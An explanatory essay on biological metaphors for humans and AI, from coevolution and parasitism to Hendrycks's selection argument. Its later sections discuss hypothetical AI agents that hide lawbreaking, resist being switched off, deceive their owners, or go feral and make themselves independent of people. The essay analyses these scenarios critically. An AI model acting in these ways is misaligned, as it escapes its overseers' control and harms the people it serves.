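# Coevolution metaphors for humans and AI: when they clarify and when they mislead

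## What does it mean to say that humans and AI coevolve?

In evolutionary biology, coevolution means that two populations, usually of different species, drive each other's evolution. One changes, the other changes in response, and that leads to further change in the first. Writers have applied the idea to people and their machines since the 1860s, and in recent years it has become a common way to talk about artificial intelligence (AI). People also call the relation between humans and AI a symbiosis, an arms race or a domestication, and they disagree about who is domesticating whom.

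When biologists say that two species coevolve, they are making a claim about inheritance and reproduction, and they can draw predictions from it. But people who say that humans and chatbots coevolve may mean only that each affects the other.

### Coevolution in the strict sense

Biologists define evolution as change in the inherited traits of a population over generations. Its best-known cause is natural selection, in which individuals vary, their offspring inherit the variation, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common.

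The definition of coevolution that most biologists cite comes from "When is it coevolution?", a short letter that the ecologist Daniel Janzen published in 1980. Yoder (2025) reprints it in *Don’t ask “when is it coevolution?” — ask “how?”*. Under this definition, coevolution occurs when a trait in one population evolves in response to a trait in a second population, and the second population then evolves in response to that change. If a plant evolves thicker seed coats because beetles eat its seeds, but the beetles do not change, the two have not coevolved.

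Janzen wrote mainly to say what should not count as coevolution, and Yoder went through those exclusions in a 2023 post of almost the same title on the blog The Molecular Ecologist. Matching traits are not enough to show that two species coevolved, because the species may have had those traits before they met. It is also not enough to show that a host shapes its parasites' evolution, unless the parasites are shown to shape the host's evolution too. Three years after Janzen's paper, the biologists Douglas Futuyma and Montgomery Slatkin suggested a still stricter definition, in which both species must change at the same time. They worried that "coevolution, too broadly defined, becomes equivalent to evolution."

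The strict standard is hard to meet outside the laboratory. Researchers have watched bacteria and the viruses that infect them adapt to each other in the lab, but in the wild they have to measure selection in two species and show that each species caused the selection on the other. For monarch butterflies and the poisonous milkweeds they feed on, a textbook pair, biologists measured selection on the plant's poisons in 2005 and selection on the butterfly's tolerance only in 2021. Yoder thinks the field should relax the standard and count any way two species have shaped each other's genetic diversity over a shared history. That seems reasonable, but even this looser standard requires evidence of inherited change on both sides, which is much more than mutual influence.

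### A worked case: newts and garter snakes

Pacific newts and the garter snakes that eat them are perhaps the best-characterised natural example at the molecular level, according to *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance*. The newts carry tetrodotoxin in their skin. This poison blocks sodium channels, the pores that nerve and muscle cells use to pass electrical signals, so it paralyses most animals that swallow a newt. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008) report in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* that the most toxic newts hold up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people.

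Some garter snakes can eat toxic prey because a few mutations have changed the shape of their muscle sodium channels where the poison binds. The mutations also weaken the muscle. del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, compared muscle from resistant and non-resistant snakes of two species. The resistant muscle twitched with about a third of the normal force in one species and about a fifth in the other.

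Poisonous newts and the snakes that eat them are thought to coevolve in a loop. Snakes that tolerate more poison survive their meals and leave more young. Once most local snakes can tolerate the usual dose, newts with somewhat more poison are the ones that escape and leave more young, which in turn favors snakes that tolerate even more. Biologists call such a series of adaptations and counter-adaptations between lineages with opposed interests an evolutionary arms race. Another classic example, noted in *Make Acetylcholine Great Again!*, is rattlesnake venom and squirrels' resistance to it.

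The evidence that each species drives the other's evolution is mixed. Hanifin and colleagues compared newts and snakes at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. Toxicity and resistance tended to be high in the same places (a rank correlation of 0.71). But at ten of the 28, the snakes could eat any local newt without slowing down, and the researchers found no places where the newts were ahead. At those ten, a little more poison would not help a newt and a little more resistance would not help a snake, so neither species currently exerts this kind of selection on the other. At six of the ten, the newts had little or no poison to begin with. At the other four, both species had extreme traits, and the snakes seem to have escaped the race, at least for now.

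In *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020) examined what predicts newt toxicity and snake resistance at nine sites in Washington and Oregon. The toxicity of local newts accounted for about half of the variation in snake resistance, and nothing else the researchers tested improved on it. Newt toxicity mostly followed the genetic relatedness of the newt populations, which accounted for about 82% of the variation. In one of the main analyses, snake resistance explained no further variation once relatedness was in the model. Hague and colleagues still think that an arms race produced the extreme toxicity in central Oregon, but across most of the area they studied, the evidence that snakes responded to newts is much stronger than the evidence that newts responded to snakes.

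This is biology's leading example of coevolution, and after decades of fieldwork one half of the loop is still partly in doubt. Two traits can increase together without coevolving, so a chart on which human reliance on AI and the abilities of AI rise together does not establish that humans and AI coevolve.

### Symbiosis, mutualism, parasitism and domestication

Symbiosis is a close, lasting association between different species. *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses* quotes the botanist Anton de Bary's definition from the 1870s, "the living together of unlike named organisms". A lichen, in which a fungus lives with an alga, is a standard example. In everyday speech the word implies that both partners gain, but biologists do not assume this. In *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes*, a consortium of researchers calls the everyday usage an error and strongly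 discourages it.

Biologists sort symbioses by their effect on each partner's fitness (roughly, its success in leaving offspring). In mutualism, both partners gain. Certain acacia trees, for example, house ants in hollow thorns and make food for them, and the ants guard the tree. In parasitism, one partner gains at the other's expense, as when the flax rust fungus infects flax. The same partner can both help and harm. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* (Bosch, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that raises the risk of ulcers and one type of stomach cancer. People who carry it also have a lower risk of childhood asthma and of some cancers higher in the digestive tract.

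These terms describe who gains from an association, not how it arose. Two species can be mutualists from the day they meet if their traits happen to suit each other, so mutualism is weak evidence of coevolution.

Domestication is the least settled of the terms. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, collected dozens of published definitions and found nine points on which they differ, including whether humans must benefit and whether one organism must control the other. Under a common short definition, given in *Domestication of the Dromedary Revisited and Its Consequences for Legislation*, humans take control of another organism's reproduction and care over many generations to secure a steady supply of what it provides. Cattle fit this definition well. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, emphasizes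 evolution instead, and objects that a rival definition would count bed bugs as domesticated but exclude racehorses. Some biologists also apply the term to ants that farm fungi. A working definition broad enough to cover these uses and the AI debate is a lasting relation in which one species shapes another's evolution. Feral animals descend from domesticated ones but breed without human control.

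### How an AI model comes about

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A developer typically starts with random weights. In pre-training, software predicts each next fragment of text in an enormous collection and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The developer then turns this predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of well-followed instructions, adjusting the weights to favor the kinds of answers that are rated highly, and setting it problems, such as programming tasks, where software can check the result.

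While training a model, the developer saves many versions and tries variations on the training recipe. Staff test the candidates for ability and safety, discard most of them, and release one or a few, either as a paid service or by publishing the weights for anyone to copy. Customers' complaints, spending and sometimes conversations inform the next model, which replaces the current one some months later. The successor may start from an older model's weights or from fresh random ones, but either way the developer reuses much of the code, data and know-how that worked before. Adjusting the weights looks more like learning within one lifetime than like selection. Any counterpart to selection is more likely to be in the choice among candidates and recipes, and in which models people keep using and copying.

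### Three claims under one word

When people say that humans and AI coevolve, they may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

In its most modest sense, coevolution means coupled change, in which people and AI systems keep altering each other. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, use the word for a feedback loop in which users' choices supply training data and the trained systems influence later choices. Hardly anyone would dispute that this happens. Coupled change doesn't require reproduction or inheritance, so the term also describes how a river and its banks alter each other.

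A different claim is that AI systems undergo natural selection, which could be true even if people never changed. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, and that competition will therefore favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that those conditions are easy to meet. Engineers with some foresight pick the variants, much as breeders do, and they can pick for docility. In a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes, "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction." So it matters a great deal whether selection is guided, with people choosing which variants get copied, or blind, with whatever copies itself best spreading. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026),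 make much the same distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios.

The strongest claim is that people and AI evolve reciprocally, as Janzen's definition requires. Inherited traits of AI systems would have to change in response to people, and people would then have to evolve in response to that change. People could evolve genetically or, if one accepts that culture evolves in a relevant sense, through changes in the skills and customs that each generation learns from the last. Writers who use the word "coevolution" often don't say which kind of change they mean. No one has shown the genetic version, and no one could have yet, because chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years.

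It is easy to move from the claim that humans and AI change each other to the much stronger claim that they will become better suited to each other. For example, someone might write, "Humans and AI are coevolving, because our data shapes the models and the models shape our habits, so like flowers and bees we will grow ever better suited to each other." The point about data and habits supports coupled change, but the comparison with flowers and bees needs much more support. Where bees and flowers have become suited to each other through coevolution, it is because poorly suited bees and flowers left fewer offspring over a great many generations. Nothing in the sentence describes a comparable process for either humans or AI.

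The data and the habits support "Like newts and snakes, we are locked into an escalating fight" just as well as they support the optimistic conclusion. If the same premise supports both equally, it probably supports neither, and each conclusion comes from the choice of animals.

Published work can run a milder form of the same risk. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) uses "co-evolutionary" for a kind of coupled change in which people and AI take on different roles and adjust to one another, while institutions keep the arrangement reciprocal and reversible. The paper then draws on the ecology of mutualism to build a mathematical model of when coexistence is stable. The model may be useful, but ecologists measure the benefits of mutualism in fitness, so anyone who borrows their theory has to say what replaces offspring. The stability results follow from the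 assumptions in Chakraborty's equations, and facts about biological mutualisms, such as the one between ants and acacias, don't give them extra support.

### Samuel Butler and the machines

The comparison dates back almost to Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859. In July 1860 his friend Asa Gray, an American botanist, likened natural selection to the way people improve their boats, and remarked that if boats could breed, they would pass on the improvements as cattle do. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, suggests that this may be the first such analogy in print.

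Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, gave the first full statement of the idea. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared under the name Cellarius in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life with its own lines of descent, in which the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He described guided selection without having the term, writing that usefulness to people has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants.

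Butler expected machines to overtake humans, who would then "become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man." He presented this as fairly comfortable, arguing that we generally treat our animals kindly and that machines would have reason to do the same for us, since they would need people to feed them, mend them and help produce their young. He wrote that "each race is dependent upon the other for innumerable benefits," which in modern terms describes a mutualism with humans as the domesticated partner. Yet he then called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how serious he was, and commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support or criticise Darwin.

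The reassuring part of the letter holds only if machines cannot reproduce without people. Butler wrote that the work of reproducing them would stay "always in our hands", but a few lines later he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs of their own. Boudry and Friederich, who quote the letter, think superintelligent AI could gravely threaten human societies if it went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

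Butler kept changing his mind about how humans and machines were related. In 1865 he described machines as extra limbs of the human body that also influenced human evolution. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, humans and machines evolved together under market pressure, and the machines had become parasites that preyed on people's taste for material comfort. The best-known label for the hopeful version of this idea, "symbiosis", comes from "Man-Computer Symbiosis", published in 1960 by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider.

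## How can a biological analogy be tested before it is used?

The claim that humans and AI will grow better suited to each other because bees and flowers did is an argument from analogy. In such an argument, two things are alike in some known ways and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. Philosophers call the familiar case, here bees and flowers, the source, and the unfamiliar one, humans and AI, the target.

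Good and bad arguments by analogy have the same form, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy. Counting similarities doesn't tell the good arguments from the bad. For example, "has the same color as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments follow the same logical rules. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

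### What has to carry over

When people hear that a battery is like a reservoir, they take it to mean that both store energy and release it to power something. Their shapes don't matter to the comparison, even though both tend to be cylindrical. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) used this example in *Structure-Mapping* to argue that analogies carry over relations between things but few of their individual attributes. People also prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. If an atom is like the solar system, the sun's greater mass carries over to the nucleus, because it helps explain why the planets circle the sun and not the reverse. The sun's greater heat plays no part in that explanation, so it does not carry over.

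Gentner calls a match in attributes alone, such as a sunflower's resemblance to the sun, a "mere appearance match". Much of the biological vocabulary around AI starts as a match of this kind. Developers speak of neurons, and of families and generations of models, but these words can't be used to make predictions until someone shows that the things they name are related to each other in the same way as their biological counterparts.

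Even a relevant similarity can mislead, because it may count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica resembles the frozen Mars of today more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, yet ancient Mars was probably the better place for life. Because cold hinders life, this similarity makes life on Mars less likely.

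In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two cases, which she called horizontal relations, from the vertical relations within each case, such as one feature causing another. On her account, an acceptable argument from analogy needs some observable similarities, a causal link in the source case between those similarities and the conclusion, and no known difference between the cases in anything essential to that link. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction with the help of an analogy with flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

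Her conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. Which differences are essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn. The philosopher Paul Bartha's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, allows for both points. The arguer must show a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A difference is critical if it breaks that connection, and other differences can be ignored.

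### A test in four steps

In coevolution the connection is nearly always causal, so Hesse's and Bartha's requirements turn into a short procedure:

1. State the conclusion about AI precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. Name the mechanism that produces the corresponding result in biology.
3. List the conditions under which that mechanism works.
4. Check each condition for AI.

The comparison with bees and flowers fails at the last step, because nothing in the case of humans and AI corresponds to the poorly suited bees and flowers that left fewer offspring. An analogy can fail even when its conclusion is true. People and AI may well grow better suited to each other for some other reason, but the argument must then rest on that reason.

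A loose analogy is enough when it is only used to pick out an idea worth testing. Darwin used one this way in a letter of 1860. He wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, along with what was known of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable", and then asked whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. Franklin did the same when he closed his list with "Let the experiment be made." A loose analogy is also enough for someone who wonders whether a chatbot resembles a parasite and then measures what happens to its users. The four steps are for people who offer the biology as evidence, for instance as a reason to worry less about AI or to regulate it more.

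Loose analogies can still do harm because they influence where people look. For many years, some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating instrument. Quantum theory later gave a different explanation for the frequencies of that light.

### Do parasites spare their hosts?

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says he would ban the release of feral AIs but doubts that they would wipe out humanity, citing a precedent from evolution: "parasites almost never kill off their host populations". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he uses the same precedent against the scenario in which a rogue AI improves itself so fast that it kills everyone before anyone can respond. The conclusion to test is that feral AI, whatever harm it did, would be very unlikely to drive humans extinct.

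Boudry's premise is sound as a statement about parasites. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a review in which only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions could be attributed to infectious disease. They think the true share is higher, because disease is easy to miss once a species has gone, but nobody disputes that most parasites leave their host species alive.

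The second step is to ask why the biological pattern would occur. Biologists once thought that parasites would inevitably become harmless, because a parasite that destroyed its hosts would lose its only resource. The 2026 paper *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* notes that experiments never confirmed a universal trend of this kind. Natural selection doesn't act on future benefits, so it can't make a parasite preserve its host species. But it can favor strains that keep each host alive long enough to spread from it.

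Multiplying inside a host helps a parasite to infect others, but it also harms the host. A strain that multiplies faster therefore infects more new hosts per day and has fewer days in which to do it. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, review the many models that biologists have built on this trade-off. If recovery is left out, the simplest of them is

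R₀ = b(a) / (m + a)

where R₀ is the number of new infections that one infected host causes when other hosts are plentiful. The extra death rate due to the parasite is a, the host's background death rate is m, and b(a) is the rate at which the infected host infects others. Because that host dies at the total rate m + a, it survives for 1/(m + a) on average, and R₀ is just the infections per day multiplied by the days. In simple models, the strain with the highest R₀ wins.

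Now suppose that harm brings diminishing returns, with b(a) = c√a for some constant c, so that a parasite must quadruple the harm to double its transmission. The slope of R₀ is then

dR₀/da = c(m − a) / [2√a (m + a)²]

This is positive when a is below m and negative when a is above m, so spread is greatest at a = m. With m = 1 and c = 10, R₀ is 4 when a is 0.25, 5 when a is 1, and 4 when a is 4. A strain that does much less or much more harm than the background death rate loses to one in between.

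This restraint is limited, since at a = m the parasite doubles the host's death rate and so halves its remaining life expectancy. It also depends on the diminishing returns. If transmission rises in direct proportion to harm, R₀ = ca/(m + a), which keeps rising however large a becomes. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, a 2021 review, states the general result that parasites evolve maximum virulence under the straight-line trade-off and intermediate virulence under the one that levels off.

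There is less evidence for the trade-off than its fame suggests. Cressler and colleagues found demonstrations of it "surprisingly uncommon", partly because few experiments measure the rates that appear in the theory. Some of its predictions have more support. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of poultry, help chickens survive without stopping them from catching or passing on the virus. Virulence therefore does less to limit the virus's spread, and the virus has grown more virulent since vaccination began. Boudry also mentions that viruses often become less lethal over time. Some do, but whether lethality rises or falls depends on how much killing the host reduces the virus's spread.

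In the formula, that cost comes entirely from the a in the denominator, which is there because a dead host stops infecting others. Suppose instead that the parasite goes on infecting new hosts for a fixed time T, whether or not the original host is alive. Then

R₀ = b(a) × T = cT√a

which rises with a and has no peak. However much harm the parasite already does, a strain that does more will spread further, so the restraint has disappeared.

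Real parasites mostly fall between these extremes, and support for the theory is mixed. The idea that parasites become more virulent if they can survive outside a host is known as the "Curse of the Pharaoh". Early models of parasites that spread only through the environment supported it only when the system was out of equilibrium, as in an epidemic. Later models supported it under most conditions, for example when a parasite also spreads directly or spreads only after its host dies. Among 16 human respiratory parasites, those that survive longer outside the body, such as smallpox, tend to kill more of the people they infect. A comparison of 16 viruses that attack the bacterium *E. coli* found the opposite pattern.

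The trade-off limits the harm to each infected host, which is not quite what Boudry's argument is about. A host population is usually saved by its own scarcity. As hosts die, each infected one meets fewer others, until it infects fewer than one on average and the parasite dies out while some hosts are still alive. McCallum and colleagues describe three ways in which this protection can fail:

- Another species, or the environment, may keep the parasite going while the vulnerable host declines.
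- Transmission may not fall as hosts become rarer, as in many sexually transmitted infections.
- A population that disease has made very small may die out by chance.

The protection is strongest against parasites that can live in only one host species. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 paper on a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, reported no known case of such a parasite driving its host entirely extinct. When parasites had caused extinctions, at least one other species had usually kept the infection going.

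### A fungus that did not spare its hosts

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians and often kills them by disrupting how the skin works. It came from the Korean peninsula, and over the past century the trade in amphibians carried it around the world to species that had never been exposed to it. A 2019 global assessment, *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked it to declines in at least 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct. Only 12% of the declining species showed any sign of recovery.

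The fungus can do this because it doesn't depend on the frogs it kills. *Survival of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Water* (Johnson and Speare, 2003) found that lake water stayed infective for seven weeks with no amphibian in it. Tadpoles carry the fungus in their mouthparts and rarely die of it, and some species tolerate it as adults. *Differential recruitment drives pathogen‐mediated competition between species in an amphibian chytridiomycosis system* (Mangan, McCallum and colleagues, 2025) reports one comparison in which 41.4% of Australia's critically endangered corroboree frogs carried the fungus where they lived alongside a tolerant species, against 2.6% where that species was absent. At sites in Arizona, removing invasive bullfrogs cleared the fungus from the whole amphibian community.

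The fungus also doesn't seem to be growing milder. Voyles, Woodhams and colleagues (2018), in *Shifts in disease dynamics in a tropical amphibian assemblage*, studied a community in which some frog species were recovering. They found the fungus as dangerous as it had been almost a decade earlier, so the recovery must have had another cause.

Parasites of every sort nearly always leave their host species alive, and that record may be enough to defend Boudry's argument without a mechanism, as Franklin's could be defended without one. But the record is dominated by old associations, which the hosts have by definition survived. *Populations of a Susceptible Amphibian Species Can Grow*, a 2012 study, gives shared evolutionary history as one of the two main reasons why host extinction is rare, and describes emerging diseases as less predictable. Feral AI would be new to humans, so the closer comparison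 is with parasites that have just reached their hosts. Most of those don't cause extinctions either, but the chytrid fungus shows that they can when they have somewhere else to live.

Boudry adds that predators rarely kill off all their prey, but he allows one exception, the large mammals that human hunters drove extinct in the late Pleistocene. He attributes those extinctions to the contest between a uniquely intelligent species and "large and dumb animals", but argues that feral AIs would have to compete with benign, domesticated ones. The hunters' intelligence surely mattered, but they could presumably also eat something else when mammoths grew scarce, so scarcity protected the mammoths no better than it protected the frogs.

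### What would count as AI depending on living humans?

The argument now depends on the fourth step. AI runs on chips and electricity, and at present people make the chips, run the power stations and repair both. Samuel Butler relied on much the same fact when he pictured people living comfortably under the machines. AI does depend on people, but in ways that differ from a parasite's dependence on its host, and the differences matter to the argument.

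Feral AI would live on computers, so its hosts may be computers rather than people. If so, Boudry's precedent suggests that feral AI would not destroy every computer, but the precedent has no bearing on whether people would survive.

Suppose people are the hosts after all. In the trade-off model, the harm a strain does limits its own spread, because it can't spread from a host it has killed. A feral AI that shut down a hospital would still copy itself just as fast, provided its data centers kept running. If the damage were bad enough to disrupt the supply of chips, it would set back every feral AI, including the harmless ones, so selection would not favor them. Something similar happens when unrelated strains share one host. In most of the models that Cressler and colleagues review, competition between such strains leads to more virulence if virulence helps a strain compete.

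Parasites evolve restraint because strains that kill their hosts too fast lose out to others across many hosts. Treating humanity as a single large host therefore doesn't help the analogy, because there would be no second population in which a gentler AI could win.

The dependence must also take effect quickly. Installed hardware would keep working for some time after people stopped making more, much as the fungus survives for weeks in lake water. Power stations, mines, chip factories and repair crews that ran without human labor would be equivalent to a tolerant frog species. It would help to know how long AI systems could keep running and copying themselves if people stopped working, which parts of the supply chain still need human labor, and whether an AI that hurt people would lose copies of itself as a result. If AI could last only days without human labor, and the systems that hurt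 people were the ones that lost copies, Boudry's analogy would have real support.

Some cases might meet the conditions, such as a hypothetical chatbot persona that spreads only when its users pass its prompts to their friends. If it left its users too ill or isolated to share anything, it would spread less than a less harmful persona, and the trade-off model would apply fairly well. Even then, the most successful persona might do its users considerable harm.

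A capable AI might also spare people because it understood that it needed them, but an AI that can plan could instead make itself independent of people first. Parasites don't plan, so their record is no evidence about which it would choose. Boudry also has reasons unrelated to parasites for doubting that feral AI would end the world, including that defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades.

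## Do AI systems evolve, or are they designed?

Anyone who compares AI to a parasite, a predator or a farm animal assumes that AI systems evolve roughly as organisms do. Engineers design these systems, but design and evolution can happen together. People designed the dachshund, in a sense, and it also evolved. The more important questions are therefore what a population becomes when people steer its evolution, and how firmly AI developers steer, rather than which word fits AI.

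### Three conditions for natural selection

Most arguments about whether AI evolves start from the work of Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Offspring tend to resemble their parents in how successfully they reproduce.

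A population evolves for as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin pointed out how little these conditions require. Offspring can inherit a trait through genes or through culture. Resources don't have to be scarce, because two strains of bacteria with more food than they can eat still undergo natural selection if one divides faster. The second condition requires only that one kind reproduce more than another, for whatever reason.

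Even molecules can meet the conditions. Lewontin describes experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman's group put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it, then added a substance that slows the copying. Ordinary RNA now took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant mutant took 2.0. If both kept up those rates for an hour, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA would increase about 42,000-fold. The researchers set up the environment in the tube, but they did not choose which RNA would multiply faster.

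### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks builds on these conditions, roughly as follows:

1. Many AI systems will exist, and they will differ.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds will spread more than others because of how they behave.
4. So natural selection will act on AI.
5. Natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior.
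6. Competition may make this selection strong enough to outweigh developers' efforts at safety.
7. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The first three steps are easy to defend. An army and an advertising agency want different things from an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), so developers will build different agents for them. Developers also adapt and imitate earlier systems, and even a model trained from scratch is heavily influenced by its predecessors. And some products always sell better than others.

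By selfish behavior, Hendrycks means behavior that spreads an agent's own information to the detriment of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He imagines two business agents, one ordered never to break the law and one ordered not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has, plus a few more, so it will tend to earn more for its owner, and other companies will copy it. He expects similar success for agents that merely seem useful, and for agents that are hard to switch off because their owners depend on them. Animals help their relatives, and they help partners that return the favor. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would make advanced AI considerate toward people, who would eventually have little to offer it.

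He treats the sixth step as a matter of degree. Selection will be stronger if there are many varied systems, if they change quickly, and if companies and countries compete hard.

### Where Boudry and Friederich object

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but think the argument's fifth step doesn't follow from its fourth. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders have long killed the dogs that bit people or kept them from mating.

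If "natural selection" includes breeding, Lewontin's conditions establish the fourth step, but the fifth is false as a general rule. If it means only blind selection, the fifth step is plausible, but the conditions don't establish the fourth. Boudry and Friederich accept either definition, as long as it stays the same from one step to the next.

Hendrycks had already answered a version of this objection in an appendix, arguing that the people who select AI systems have little real freedom. A company picks the agent that keeps it in business, which may not be the one it would ideally want, and if it picks a gentler one, a rival will not. He concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection." He also cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who wrote in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that the difference between artificial and natural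 selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but they say it is decisive for what the population evolves into, and the example of dogs seems to support them.

The objection succeeds against the seven steps, but the appendix contains a separate argument that doesn't rely on Lewontin: competition pushes companies toward agents that cut corners. Whether this claim about markets is true depends on what customers and regulators reward. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines have competed fiercely while flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and helped bankrupt the airline.

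The airline comparison is good evidence that competition doesn't always erode safety. But plane crashes are public, while the agents that succeed in Hendrycks's account are the ones that avoid getting caught. Buyers and regulators can punish harms they see, but a profitable harm that stays hidden may keep spreading. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors because it can go wrong in many more ways, and that people might deliberately select for dangerous traits, as an army might when choosing weapons.

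Hendrycks also stretches the word "selfish" to cover any AI system that puts people out of work, even if it has no notion of what a person is. A power loom would be selfish by that standard. Competition may well favor this kind of selfishness, but it is very different from that of an agent that deceives its owners to avoid being switched off.

### Placing AI in a Darwinian space

Definitions like Lewontin's have to cover every case of natural selection, so they are not very informative about any particular one. *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (O'Connor, 2012) reviews a book in which Godfrey-Smith tries to address this problem by scoring populations on several scales and treating the scores as coordinates in a "Darwinian space". Populations in one region of the space are paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures. Others are marginal cases,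 in which something like natural selection happens but produces little.

The cells of the human body show why the scores matter. According to *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, they meet Lewontin's conditions without being a paradigm case. The number of descendants a cell leaves depends mostly on its place in the body and very little on its own traits. Selection among the cells is therefore weak, and they usually cooperate for decades, with cancer as the exception. A population can meet all three conditions for a long time without its members becoming selfish, though this may not last.

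AI scores high on some scales and low on others. One scale is the accuracy of copying, which must be high enough to preserve useful traits but not perfect, because perfect copying produces no variation for selection to act on. After repairs, cells like ours make at most about one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy. Computers copy a model's weights almost flawlessly, so a million copies of one model don't evolve by themselves. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution for the same reason. New variants of a model come from further training. A model trained from fresh random weights inherits none of its predecessor's weights, so whether AI is copied accurately depends on what counts as inherited.

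In paradigm cases of evolution, changes are small and make small differences to an organism's success, which lets a population improve step by step. AI developers often take larger steps and sometimes replace a whole design, because they can partly predict the result. It is harder to say whether small changes to a model make small differences to its success, and O'Connor doubts that one number could measure this for any population. If half of all possible changes have no effect and the other half have very large effects, the average may be the same as if every change had a moderate effect.

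Animals inherit nearly everything from their parents, but AI companies borrow freely from rivals, so the lineages of AI systems mix. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has little effect when this happens. That seems overstated, because bacteria often pass genes between lineages and still evolve effectively.

Two more of Godfrey-Smith's scales concern competition and luck. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that competition to reproduce is a core feature of paradigm cases. AI models compete for customers and chips, but downloading one free model takes nothing away from the others. As for luck, an animal's success is more Darwinian if it comes from the animal's own traits than if lightning killed its rivals. AI models succeed partly on their merits and partly because of who sells them. Hendrycks gives a similar example from software: Microsoft's monopoly protected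 Internet Explorer for years before better browsers displaced it.

Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to a scale based on who does the selecting. This scale isn't on Godfrey-Smith's list as O'Connor reports it, but Godfrey-Smith called the list incomplete, so there is room to add it. People currently decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release, which puts AI near the guided end of the scale.

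The case against expecting AI to be selfish depends entirely on this addition. Sheepdogs would score about as high as wolves on all the other scales, since their genes, small variations and family trees work the same way. Sheepdogs are gentler with people because people chose which dogs to breed. AI changes in large steps and has tangled lineages, which may make it less Darwinian, but neither is a reason to expect it to be less selfish.

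### Directing variation and choosing survivors

People can steer evolution by influencing which variants arise or by choosing which ones survive. Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of survivors more important, and plant breeding supports their view. Some breeders irradiate seeds to cause random mutations, then keep the plants they like. The mutations have no direction, yet the crop still comes to suit the breeder. The reverse can be true of a computer virus. A programmer plans every line of it, but once it is released, the versions that spread are the ones that antivirus software misses.

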